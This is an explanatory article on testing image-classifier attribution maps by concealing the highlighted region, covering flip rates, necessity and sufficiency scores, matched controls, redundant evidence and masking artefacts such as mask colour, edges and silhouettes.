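# Testing explanations of image classifiers by concealing the highlighted region

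## What is a concealment test, and what claim does it test?

A concealment test checks an explanation of an image classifier. The explanation marks part of a picture as the reason the model chose its class. The tester hides that part, runs the model on the altered picture and checks whether the class changes. For example, if a model labels a photograph "husky" and the explanation highlights the dog's muzzle, the tester paints over the muzzle and sees whether the output is still "husky". Researchers use the test to compare explanation methods, and it can also help a developer or an auditor decide how far to trust the explanation of a particular decision.

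### Classifiers, class scores and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class on a fixed list. Most models in this literature are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. The network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), a typical early case, learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each picture, such a network computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class score is the logit or probability that the model gives to the class under discussion. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

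An attribution map assigns each pixel or patch of a picture an importance score for one class score of one model. Software usually draws it as a coloured overlay, and many papers call it a saliency map or a heat map. Dozens of methods can compute these maps, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. Anyone with two different maps of the same prediction needs a way to choose between them, and judging by eye is unreliable.

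Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Grad-CAM*, will serve as the example of how a map comes about. A convolutional network passes the picture through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of feature maps, grids whose cells record how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place. Grad-CAM takes the stack from the last convolutional layer. For each feature map Aₖ it computes the gradient of the class's logit (how much the logit would rise if the activity in a cell rose slightly) and averages this over all the cells to get a single weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero, so that only places favouring the class remain:

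map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In VGG, a standard network of the time, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the picture. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can pick out a dog's head but hardly its whiskers. The gradient is computed for one class, so the map changes with the class. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, for example, the "tiger cat" map covers the cat and the "boxer" map covers the dog.

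### The procedure

With a map in hand, the test runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the picture and note the predicted class.
2. Compute the attribution map for that class.
3. Rank the pixels by importance and keep the top k per cent.
4. Replace those pixels with something else, such as black, the mean colour or a blur. This substitute is the replacement value.
5. Run the model again and compare the two labels.

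*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) writes the third and fourth steps as x_α = x ⊙ (1 − M_α), where x is the picture, M_α is a mask that is 1 at the most important fraction α of the pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. This multiplies the most important pixels by zero, which turns them black.

The tester has to choose both k and the replacement value, and both choices can affect the result. With k at 90 per cent, little of the picture remains visible, so the label is likely to change whatever the map highlighted. The colour, edges and shape of a black patch can also shift the output by themselves (a masking artefact). Elisha and colleagues used black by default and varied α from 0.1 to 0.9.

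The usual summary of results over a set of pictures is the flip rate, but papers define it differently. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as the fraction of examples whose top class changes. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on conservation monitoring, counts a flip when the model's confidence in the target falls below a chosen threshold, even if no other class scores higher.

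### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus hid parts of pictures for a slightly different purpose, to find out whether their network located the object in a scene or just used the surroundings. They moved a grey square across a test photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, the label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the label became "tennis ball".

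In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The pattern that activates a network most strongly may therefore not be the one that most affects the class score, which is a reason to test an explanation map against the network's output as well as its internal activity.

Zeiler and Fergus hid parts of an image to make a map, whereas a concealment test hides parts of an image to check a map that another method made. Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two uses in the Grad-CAM paper, taking patch-by-patch occlusion as their reference for what the model depended on. Across 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM's ranking of patches correlated with the occlusion ranking at 0.254, against 0.168 for an older method called Guided Backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more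 faithful, which is true by that measure, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak.

### Three claims about a highlighted region

Suppose again that the map highlights the husky's muzzle. A reader may conclude that the model relied on the muzzle in this picture, or that the model would have produced "husky" from the muzzle alone. The most ambitious conclusion is that the model recognises huskies in general by their muzzles. The muzzle would then be class-representative evidence, provisionally defined here as a feature that the model uses for a class and that recurs across members of the class.

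Hiding the muzzle tests only whether the model relied on it in this photograph. To learn whether the muzzle was enough for the label, the tester must hide everything else instead. No edit to a single picture can show what is typical of huskies. The Pomeranian's face mattered in a photograph where it was visible, but the model would need other features to correctly label a Pomeranian seen from behind.

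Claims about a class need evidence from many of its members. *Extending XReason* (2025) builds a class-level explanation by extracting the important features of each training example that the model assigns to the class and pooling them. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier masked the same part of the face (left eye, right eye or nose) in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the network's internal features changed from one dog to the next. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, the eyes and nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079, while random parts of the dog scored 0.107. By the seventh layer the scores were nearly equal, at about 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random ones. Five dogs is a tiny sample, and the test measured changes in internal features, not in the class score. But unlike a single concealment, it covered several members of the class and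 compared the face parts with parts chosen at random.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A map may also look right but misrepresent the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does.

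The standard example involves chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied radiographs from several hospital systems. In one system, 34.2 per cent of the images were positive for pneumonia, and in another, 1.2 per cent were. Because of this difference, ranking the images from those two systems by hospital alone, without using anything in the picture, predicted pneumonia with a score of 0.861 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two systems. One of its cues was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view.

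That result concerns a network whose task was to identify hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, provide more direct evidence for a diagnostic model. The attribution maps of their COVID-19 classifiers often highlighted laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the patient is which. The researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. Inserting the marker style more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Both swaps changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The random patches were a matched control, meaning a region of equal size and shape, elsewhere in the same image, that receives the same treatment.

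For such a model, a map that highlights only the lungs would look right to a radiologist but misrepresent how the model works. A faithful map would highlight the marker, even though it is medically irrelevant. Maps that look medically sensible can also differ in how faithful they are. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that most of the class-specific methods they tried on breast MRI scans located the lesion in malignant cases, but hiding the regions that the methods ranked highest affected the model's confidence to quite different degrees.

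A concealment test concerns faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model. It does not rely on people's judgments of the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it is always possible to find a case where it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is and on which inputs.

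### Necessity and sufficiency, with numbers

Two older notions make the claims about a single picture precise. A region is necessary if the prediction fails without it. It is sufficient if the prediction holds with it alone. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turned these into scores. Write s(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the original input x, and R for the region that the explanation picks out. Then:

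comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R only)

The score s is always for the class predicted on the original input, even if the model predicts another class after the edit. High comprehensiveness counts in favour of the explanation, and so does low sufficiency, despite the name. Suppose the husky scores 0.90 in full, 0.30 with the muzzle hidden and 0.85 with only the muzzle showing. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, and both results favour the muzzle as the explanation. A negative comprehensiveness would mean that the model became more confident when the highlighted region was hidden.

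DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to measure the gap between plausible and faithful explanations on film reviews. They ranked the words of each review by the network's attention weights and, separately, by LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The attention ranking agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280). But removing LIME's top-ranked words lowered the class probability more, by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the attention ranking and 0.058 for random rankings.

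Removing part of an input is easier with text than with images, because a tester can delete words and still have a string of words. Removed pixels have to be replaced with something, so for an image "x without R" always means "x with R replaced", and the score depends in part on the replacement value.

A region can be sufficient without being necessary. If a photograph shows two huskies, either one may be enough for the label, and hiding one may change nothing. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) gives the example of a seal. The smallest region sufficient for a confident classification consisted of fragments, including parts of the whiskered face, that a person would struggle to recognise, yet the classifier was still over 90 per cent confident. The smallest region whose removal prevented a confident classification was much larger, because it had to include all the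 evidence for a seal. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses "complete" only for a set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

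Checking whether the label changes is a coarse, yes-or-no measure of comprehensiveness. If hiding the region cuts the score from 0.90 to 0.48 and the nearest rival rises to 0.40, the model loses nearly half its confidence but the label stays the same. In another picture, the score might start at 0.36, with a rival at 0.34, and hiding the region might shift them to 0.33 and 0.35. The label then changes even though the score fell by only 0.03. For this reason, *On Thin Ice* reports the average drop in confidence alongside the flip rate, with a separate figure for cases where the label did not change. Deletion and insertion curves show in more detail how the score changes as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance.

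### The likeness to an attack

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the inputs the model was trained on, so the model's output on it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. A photograph with its middle blacked out may well be such an input. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the model's prediction. In both an adversarial attack and a concealment test, someone edits the input to make the label change and counts the change as a success.

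An adversarial attack can change a classifier's label without hiding anything. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so slightly that a person would not notice, and VGG then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, although both animals were still in full view. A new label after an edit therefore does not prove that the edit removed evidence.

An attacker uses the model to search for a small change that alters its output. In a concealment test, the map determines which pixels to hide before the model sees the altered image, and the change is usually large and obvious. The distinction is not absolute, because a gradient method such as Grad-CAM already uses the model's sensitivities to make the map. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes the distinction by using an attack to find the important features. In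 one of its examples, altering the door segment of a car changed the label from "convertible" to "sports car".

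## What does a change of class after concealment show?

Researchers who propose attribution methods usually treat the result of a concealment test as direct evidence of whether the highlighted region mattered. *Region-CAM* (2025), which introduces a method in the same family as Grad-CAM, reports a typical experiment with VGG16 on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The paper treats a large fall in accuracy and confidence as a sign of a good map, and a slight fall as a sign that the region may matter little to the prediction. Either reading can be wrong, because the label can change when the region was irrelevant or stay the same when the model relied on it.

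### The strength of a label change

It helps to treat the label change as evidence for a hypothesis, namely that the model relied on what the region contained. The strength of that evidence depends on two rates. The hit rate is how often the label changes when a tester hides a region that the model did rely on. The false-alarm rate is how often it changes when the region was irrelevant. By Bayes' rule, a label change multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by the ratio of the two:

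odds after = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

Suppose a region is equally likely to be real evidence or irrelevant before the test, and the hit rate is 90 per cent. In 200 tests, 100 on each kind of region, concealing real evidence changes the label 90 times. If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, concealing irrelevant regions changes it another 10 times, so a label change raises the probability that the region is real evidence to 90 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is 60 per cent, concealing irrelevant regions changes the label 60 times, and the same observation raises the probability only to 90 in 150, or 60 per cent.

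The starting odds also matter. If only one region in ten is real evidence, even the favourable pair of rates (90 and 10 per cent) yields as many false alarms as hits, so a label change leaves a 50 per cent probability that the region is real evidence. Anyone who tests many regions and keeps the ones that change the label faces this problem. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, treat it as a multiple-testing problem. They replace features with uninformative content, test whether the prediction differs significantly from what would then be expected, and try to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant features among those declared important. One of their two procedures provably controls that rate but was not yet practical on a large scale. The other is approximate and works on real data.

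*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) also uses hypothesis tests, but there the user must decide how the model behaves from the attribution output alone. A concealment test adds information because the tester runs the model again. How much it adds depends on the two rates, which nobody knows in advance.

### Matched controls

The tester can estimate the false-alarm rate by hiding several matched control patches in turn and counting how often the label changes. If 12 of 20 control patches change it, the rate is about 60 per cent, and a change under the highlighted region means little because a masking artefact could explain it. Class scores allow a finer comparison than labels. If the highlighted region were no different from a random patch, there would be only a one-in-twenty chance that hiding it lowered the score more than hiding any of 19 random patches did.

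A random patch may land on the dog's flank and hide real evidence, which makes the estimated false-alarm rate too high. It may also land on plain sky at the edge of the picture, where a mask probably disturbs the model less than in the middle, which makes the estimate too low. Choosing neighbouring patches with a similar texture reduces the second error but makes the first more likely.

In *Label-free ultraviolet photoacoustic microscopy for multiscale structural phenotyping of epithelial morphogenesis*, researchers classified images of wrinkled intestinal tissue and hid the regions with the highest attribution. Confidence in the predicted class fell by 0.0273 on average, against 0.0063 for random regions of the same size. This roughly fourfold difference supports the attribution map on average, but the reported spreads (0.0289 and 0.0139) are larger than the averages, so the result is weak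 evidence about any single image. A fall of under three percentage points would also rarely change the predicted class, so a test that counted only class changes might have missed the effect.

The hit rate is harder to estimate, because the tester needs cases in which the model's real evidence is known. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) made such cases in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* by training classifiers to detect one chosen feature of skin lesions, such as a pigment network. Their audit uses an image generator to change a feature from absent to present, rather than concealing anything, and records how far the classifier's logit moves. A concealment test could be checked on the same kind of classifier, since a sound method should identify the feature that the classifier learned. The audit did so for all 16 of the main control classifiers,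 while a rival method based on the networks' internal activity did so for 11. The 16 classifiers covered only four features, with four classifiers each, so they are not 16 independent successes.

Two of the team's failures are also instructive. An earlier control classifier was meant to detect a "blue-whitish veil", but its two groups of training images differed more in blood vessels and pigment network than in the veil. The audit pointed to those other features, so the veil was a poor choice of known answer. The team also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which removed any real link between features and labels, but the audit still found statistically significant responses in some of them. The first of these had seemed inert, with a largest response of 0.023 times the typical figure for real melanoma classifiers, but only because its logits barely varied. After the team rescaled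 each classifier's response by the spread of its logits, the ratio was 0.47. A control is therefore informative only if its scores are on a scale comparable to those of the real classifiers.

### Redundant evidence

By the same reasoning, an unchanged label should count against the map. With a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, an unchanged label lowers the probability that the model used the region from 50 to 10 per cent. Redundant evidence in the image weakens this inference more than it weakens the inference from a changed label. If the model often has a second source of evidence, so that hiding a region it used changes the label only half the time, an unchanged label lowers the probability only to 36 per cent, while a changed label still raises it to 83 per cent.

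Suppose a toy classifier's dog score is max(a, b), where a measures the evidence from a dog on the left and b from a dog on the right. Both are 1, so the score is 1. If a tester hides only the left dog, the score is max(0, 1), which is still 1, and hiding only the right dog gives the same result. The score falls to 0 only when both are hidden. A tester who conceals one dog at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, although the score depends entirely on them. This is a known failure of the "but-for" test of causation, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the suspected cause. Under the definition of causation that *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* adopts, the two dogs together are the cause and each is part of it.

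Real classifiers quite often have this kind of redundancy. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a smallest region that, shown alone, keeps at least 90 per cent of the model's original confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into a 7 by 7 grid and found more than one such region in about 30 per cent of them, allowing an overlap of one grid cell. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) searched without a fixed grid and allowed no overlap. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, they found two or more sufficient regions in 1,871 of 3,923 ImageNet pictures, or 48 per cent. Neither search was exhaustive, so the true share may be higher.

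In one example, a picture of a tennis player, the classifier could label the image "racket" from any one of three small regions. Two contained parts of the racket and gave a confidence of about 0.23 each, and the third was a piece of the player's shorts, which gave 0.25. A tester who hid the racket and saw no change of class might therefore reject a map that had correctly highlighted it.

However, an image with two sufficient regions can still lose its label when one of them is hidden. The other region is enough for the label when shown alone, but showing more of the picture with it can change the label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* gives the example of a ladybird for which a small set of pixels was enough for the right label. Restoring a few more pixels of the photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The practical remedy is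 to hide candidate regions together as well as separately, but trying every combination quickly becomes impossible, since a 7 by 7 grid already has 2⁴⁹ of them.

### The lead over the runner-up

A label changes only when some other class overtakes the original one. Let z_c be the logit of the predicted class and z_r that of the runner-up, so that the lead is z_c − z_r. If concealment lowers the first by Δ_c and the second by Δ_r, the runner-up overtakes when

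Δ_c − Δ_r > z_c − z_r

Suppose hiding the muzzle lowers the husky logit by 2 in two photographs and doesn't change the other logits. In the first photograph, the husky logit starts at 8.0 and the logit for the malamute, a similar breed, is 7.5. The husky logit falls to 6.0, so the label changes to malamute. In the second, the malamute logit is only 3.0 and the label stays the same, even though the muzzle contributed as much to the husky logit as it did in the first. In a third photograph, the muzzle might support both breeds equally, so that hiding it lowers both logits by 3. Their order would then stay the same however much the model had relied on the muzzle to recognise a dog.

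The new label is therefore informative. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* reports that it was often closely related to the old one. When a colobus monkey's muzzle was concealed, the label changed to guenon, another monkey, and a ladybird was relabelled as a leaf beetle. The network seems to have used the muzzle to identify the kind of monkey, while the rest of the picture was enough for "monkey". Saying that hiding the muzzle "destroyed the prediction" would therefore overstate the effect. The pattern has exceptions, such as a photograph that the network had already mislabelled as an ox and then labelled "moped" after concealment.

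The size of the hidden region also affects whether the same inequality holds. Suppose the lead is 2 logits and every cell of a 7 by 7 grid contributes 0.1 to it. Hiding any 21 cells, or 43 per cent of the picture, then removes 2.1 logits and changes the label. A map that highlights that many cells passes the test even if they were chosen at random, so a matched control must hide a region of the same size.

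Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count a visual cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers the class's logit by more than a set threshold, whether or not the label changes. They also discard edited pictures with obvious artefacts. Their measure is more sensitive than a label change, but if a mask lowers every logit by the same amount, the measure registers a drop even though the probabilities do not change. It is better to record the logit, the probability and the lead together.

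### A region the network cannot see

The test is conclusive when the network cannot use the highlighted region. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that cannot use the bottom of its input and checked whether attribution maps highlighted that part anyway. They presented an extended abstract of the paper at IJCAI, an AI conference, in 2025.

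The network is a modified VGG16. Its last convolutional layer produces 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, which the next layer combines. The researchers fixed every connection from the lower nine rows of cells at zero and trained the rest as usual. Each convolution mixes neighbouring positions, so cells in the upper five rows still draw on some pixels further down. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the picture, therefore cannot affect the output. The network still ranked the right class first for 66.5 per cent of test pictures, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the block.

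They made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the dead zone. Each picture in one set joins two photographs, while an image generator made the pictures in the other. They then divided the Euclidean norm of each map inside the dead zone by its norm over the whole picture, so the ratio is not a share of the area. Any ratio above zero is an error.

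| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM fails here because its weight for a feature map is the same in every cell. If a feature map responds to fur, and fur in the upper rows raises the class score, the weight is positive. Grad-CAM then applies that weight to fur in the lower rows too, where it has no effect on the score. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so the lower rows, where the gradients are zero, come out blank. But its maps are always empty over the bottom 61 per cent of the picture, although only 24 per cent has no effect on the network's output.

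Concealing the dead zone cannot change the output, whatever the replacement value. Redundancy cannot explain the lack of change, because the dead zone has no influence for another region to duplicate. A map that highlights the dead zone is therefore wrong, at least there. We know this because of how the researchers built the network, and we could not be sure of it in an ordinary model. The usual test, which conceals the whole highlighted region, could well miss the error. Grad-CAM highlights the animal outside the dead zone as well as the one inside it, so concealing both could change the label and lead the tester to accept the map. Concealing the two animals separately would reveal the error.

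### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Concealing the region often just lowers the class score, and the tester has to interpret the drop. Lei You (2026) argues in *DECAF* (Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, And Fragility) that the size of a response measures how strongly a model reacts but doesn't show what the reaction means. DECAF starts with two pictures that differ in one respect, such as the original and a version with one region replaced, and reveals both step by step from the same uninformative image, such as a heavy blur. At each stage t, from 0 to 1, it records the difference r(t) between the two class scores. When both pictures are fully revealed, this difference is d = r(1).

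The method sorts the responses by comparing them with d. If d is at least as large as a chosen threshold, ignoring its sign, responses with the same sign as d count as evidence (E) and responses with the opposite sign as contradiction (C). If d is below the threshold, every response counts as fragility (F), because the model reacted along the way to a difference that hardly matters in the end. Averaged over the stages, the three add up exactly to the ordinary size of the response:

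average |r(t)| = E + C + F

For instance, with a threshold of 0.02 and three equally weighted stages, differences of 0.10, −0.10 and 0.30 give E = 0.133 and C = 0.033. Differences of 0.25, −0.24 and 0.01 have the same average size as the first set, 0.167, but all of it counts as fragility.

Lei You applied this to 72 classifiers on ImageNet-9, a set of pictures in nine broad classes in which the background changes while the object stays the same. The study needed a check that did not depend on DECAF, so it defined three behaviours from the models' predictions alone:

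- For evidence, a random background in place of one typical of the object's class changed the label or cut the true class's probability by at least 0.20.
- For contradiction, the model switched to the class that the new background suggested.
- For fragility, the swap made almost no difference, but a separate corruption such as blur or noise changed the label or moved the probability by at least 0.20.

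In 96.4 per cent of 8,289 matched comparisons, where the average response differed by at most 5 per cent, the largest of E, C and F corresponded to a behaviour that the model showed. Response size alone scored 35.0 per cent. This gap overstates the advantage, because a single number gives no way to choose among three categories and so scores near chance by design. Within narrow bands of response size, the advantage is smaller, at 0.677 against 0.517 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

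The total response also depended on how the pictures were revealed. It rose by nearly 80 per cent when Lei You uncovered them patch by patch instead of fading them in, using the same models and final pictures. Fragility more than quadrupled. A tester who measured the drop in score on partly hidden pictures could therefore see a much larger effect even though the evidence had barely changed.

A concealment test normally yields one number, the drop between the full picture and the masked one. If those two pictures are DECAF's final pair, the drop is d, and it is a good guide to the effect of that edit. On ImageNet-9, d alone was better than E at identifying the cases in which the background swap mattered (0.960 against 0.930 on the same scale). It is a weaker guide to other edits. On FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with removable parts, Lei You ranked the parts using one kind of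 replacement and checked the rankings with two others. Following the response over nine stages raised the rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.406. On ImageNet, where the check used the same deletion as the ranking, the gain was only 0.007.

DECAF does not identify the cause of a response. It takes the final pair as given, so it counts a drop in the class score as evidence whether the black patch hid something the model depends on or lowered the score through its own colour or outline. To tell these causes apart, the tester still has to put the same patch elsewhere in the picture and check the score.

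## How can the mask itself change the class?

If the same patch changes the class wherever a tester puts it, the mask is probably responsible. A patch of flat colour can alter a prediction in at least five ways. Its colour can count for or against a class, its edges add contours, its outline can resemble an object, many small patches can act as noise, and a model may default to a particular class when much of the picture is blank. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls the overall effect missingness bias, a systematic distortion of predictions that comes from how a tester represents missing pixels.

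### The colour of the mask

An image has no pixel value that means "missing". Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, point out that whatever value replaces a pixel still enters the network's calculations. Let x be the pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, v the replacement value and g the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. For small changes,

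change in score ≈ g × (v − x)

A black mask therefore changes a bright pixel (0.9) nine times as much as a dark one (0.1). In a photograph of a black dog on snow, painting the dog black hardly alters the picture, while painting an equal area of snow black changes almost every pixel in it by most of the available range. A tester who compared the two might conclude that the network had relied on the snow. A white mask would create the opposite problem. The formula only roughly estimates such large changes in the score, but the difference in how much the pixels change is exact.

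The mask's colour can also be evidence for another class. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that ResNet-50 often labelled a picture of a prairie grouse "black grouse" when a black mask covered the bird. So when masking changes the label to a closely related species, the mask may have added a feature of that species rather than merely removed a detail of the original.

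Milder replacement values reduce the problem but don't remove it. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, hid single patches of 14 by 14 pixels in 244 ImageNet photographs and recorded how far ResNet-50's logit moved. When they filled the patches with constant grey, 22.4 per cent of background patches moved the logit more than the median object patch did, compared with 16.2 per cent when they used each patch's own average colour. Some of those background patches may be real evidence, but the choice of fill affected how many looked important.

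### Black against white deletion

The same formula shows why black and white masks can identify different pixels as important. Darkening a pixel should lower the class score where the gradient is positive and raise it where the gradient is negative, and brightening should do the opposite. A standard gradient map discards the sign, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of pixel.

Llorente and colleagues made separate maps for darkening and brightening. The positive map ranks the pixels that should hurt the prediction when darkened, and the negative map ranks those that should hurt it when brightened. They replaced pixels in order of importance and recorded the share of pictures that kept their original label, averaged over the whole course of deletion. A lower number means that the label changed sooner. These are the results for two of their networks, one trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class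 set of small pictures, and one tested on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Replacement and map | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Black, standard map | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Black, positive map | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| White, standard map | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| White, negative map | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Which pixels matter depends on the colour of the mask. The pixels that did the most damage when blackened were not the ones that did the most damage when whitened, even though the standard map scores about the same with either colour.

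Llorente and colleagues regard the matched tests as easier to interpret because the tester knows in advance what each replacement should do. That is a fair point, but matching also gives the matched maps an advantage. A map of the pixels most sensitive to darkening should do well in a test that darkens them. The result confirms that the gradient's sign predicts the effect of a change in brightness, but it does not show that the network relied on what those pixels depicted.

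### Edges

Early layers of a convolutional network contain filters that respond to sudden changes in brightness. The simplest one subtracts each pixel from its neighbour. On a smooth patch of sky with values 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, its output is zero everywhere. If a tester blacks out the last two pixels, the row becomes 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, and the filter responds strongly at the border of the mask, although the original sky had no edge.

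Balasubramanian and Feizi looked for this effect inside ResNet-50. They masked a square in the middle of a dog photograph with zeros and found a bright line of activity along the square's top edge after the first block of layers. They suggest that the abrupt step triggered edge-sensitive filters. Padding the border with averages of neighbouring values helped remove the line. This evidence concerns the network's internal activity, so it does not establish how often edges alone change a label.

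The total length of the mask's edges depends on how the tester divides the hidden area. A single square of 100 by 100 pixels has a border 400 pixels long. A hundred separate squares of 10 by 10 pixels cover the same area but have borders totalling 4,000 pixels.

### The outline of the mask

If a tester cuts a mask to fit an object exactly, the object's silhouette stays in the picture. In one of Balasubramanian and Feizi's examples, the mask over a pair of sunglasses is shaped like sunglasses. The silhouette can keep the class from changing and lead the tester to conclude wrongly that the hidden object did not matter.

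To estimate the effect of the mask's shape, the researchers cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner of the picture. The scrambled mask has the same colour and area but no recognisable outline. It also uncovers parts of the object, so its results are useful only for comparing masking methods. The researchers tested black masks, grey masks and their own method, which keeps the network from processing the masked region. Of the three, their method gave the lowest average accuracy when the object was hidden and the highest with the scrambled mask. One would expect this pattern if the silhouette had been helping the network under the black and grey masks.

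Black and grey masks reduced accuracy on sunglasses and obelisks much less than their method did. Colour may explain part of this, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks often grey. A plain rectangle avoids reproducing the object's silhouette, but it may cover neighbouring evidence such as the wearer's nose, and it may not be neutral for a model with classes for boxes and crates.

### Scattered pixels

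Erasing scattered pixels can change a classifier's label even when erasing the same number in one region does not. Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, give the example of a guenon that VGG-16 classified correctly. They erased the 4,000 pixels ranked highest by an attribution map, about 8 per cent of a picture at VGG's usual size. The label stayed the same when those pixels were concentrated in the centre of the monkey's face, but changed to "shower cap" when they erased 4,000 pixels at random. Under the usual rule that erasing important pixels should change the label, the random map would have passed the test and the map of the face would have failed.

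Balasubramanian and Feizi found the same reversal across many pictures. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the course of masking. The average was 0.181 when they hid patches in random order and 0.340 when they hid the most important first, so the random order did more harm. When they instead hid irregular segments that followed the contours of the picture, hiding the most important first did more harm, with an average of 0.200 against 0.347 for random order. Their explanation is that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, both ImageNet classes, while the most important squares tend to form one solid block.

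The size of the masked pieces also matters. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), random masking sometimes reduced performance far more on a grid of 56 by 56 cells than on one of 16 by 16. The problem also affects current comparisons of explanation methods. Danese and colleagues tested 13 methods on VGG16 by deleting pixels in order of importance, 1 per cent at a time. A random map scored 0.090, where lower is better, and beat 11 of them. When they restored pixels to a blurred picture instead, the random map came last. A method that loses to random order in a deletion test may therefore be bad, or the pixels it ranks highest may just be close together.

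### A default class

A classifier with a fixed list of classes has to choose one of them even when most of the picture is blank. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of their brain-scan classifier, which correctly labelled a full scan "tumour". When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across scans, the drift towards "healthy" persisted even when they avoided hiding the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

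A concealment test on such a model would mistake irrelevant tissue for evidence of a tumour. It would also be nearly useless for checking explanations of a "healthy" prediction. If every mask pushes the model towards "healthy", concealing the evidence for that class will not change the label, even if the map locates that evidence perfectly.

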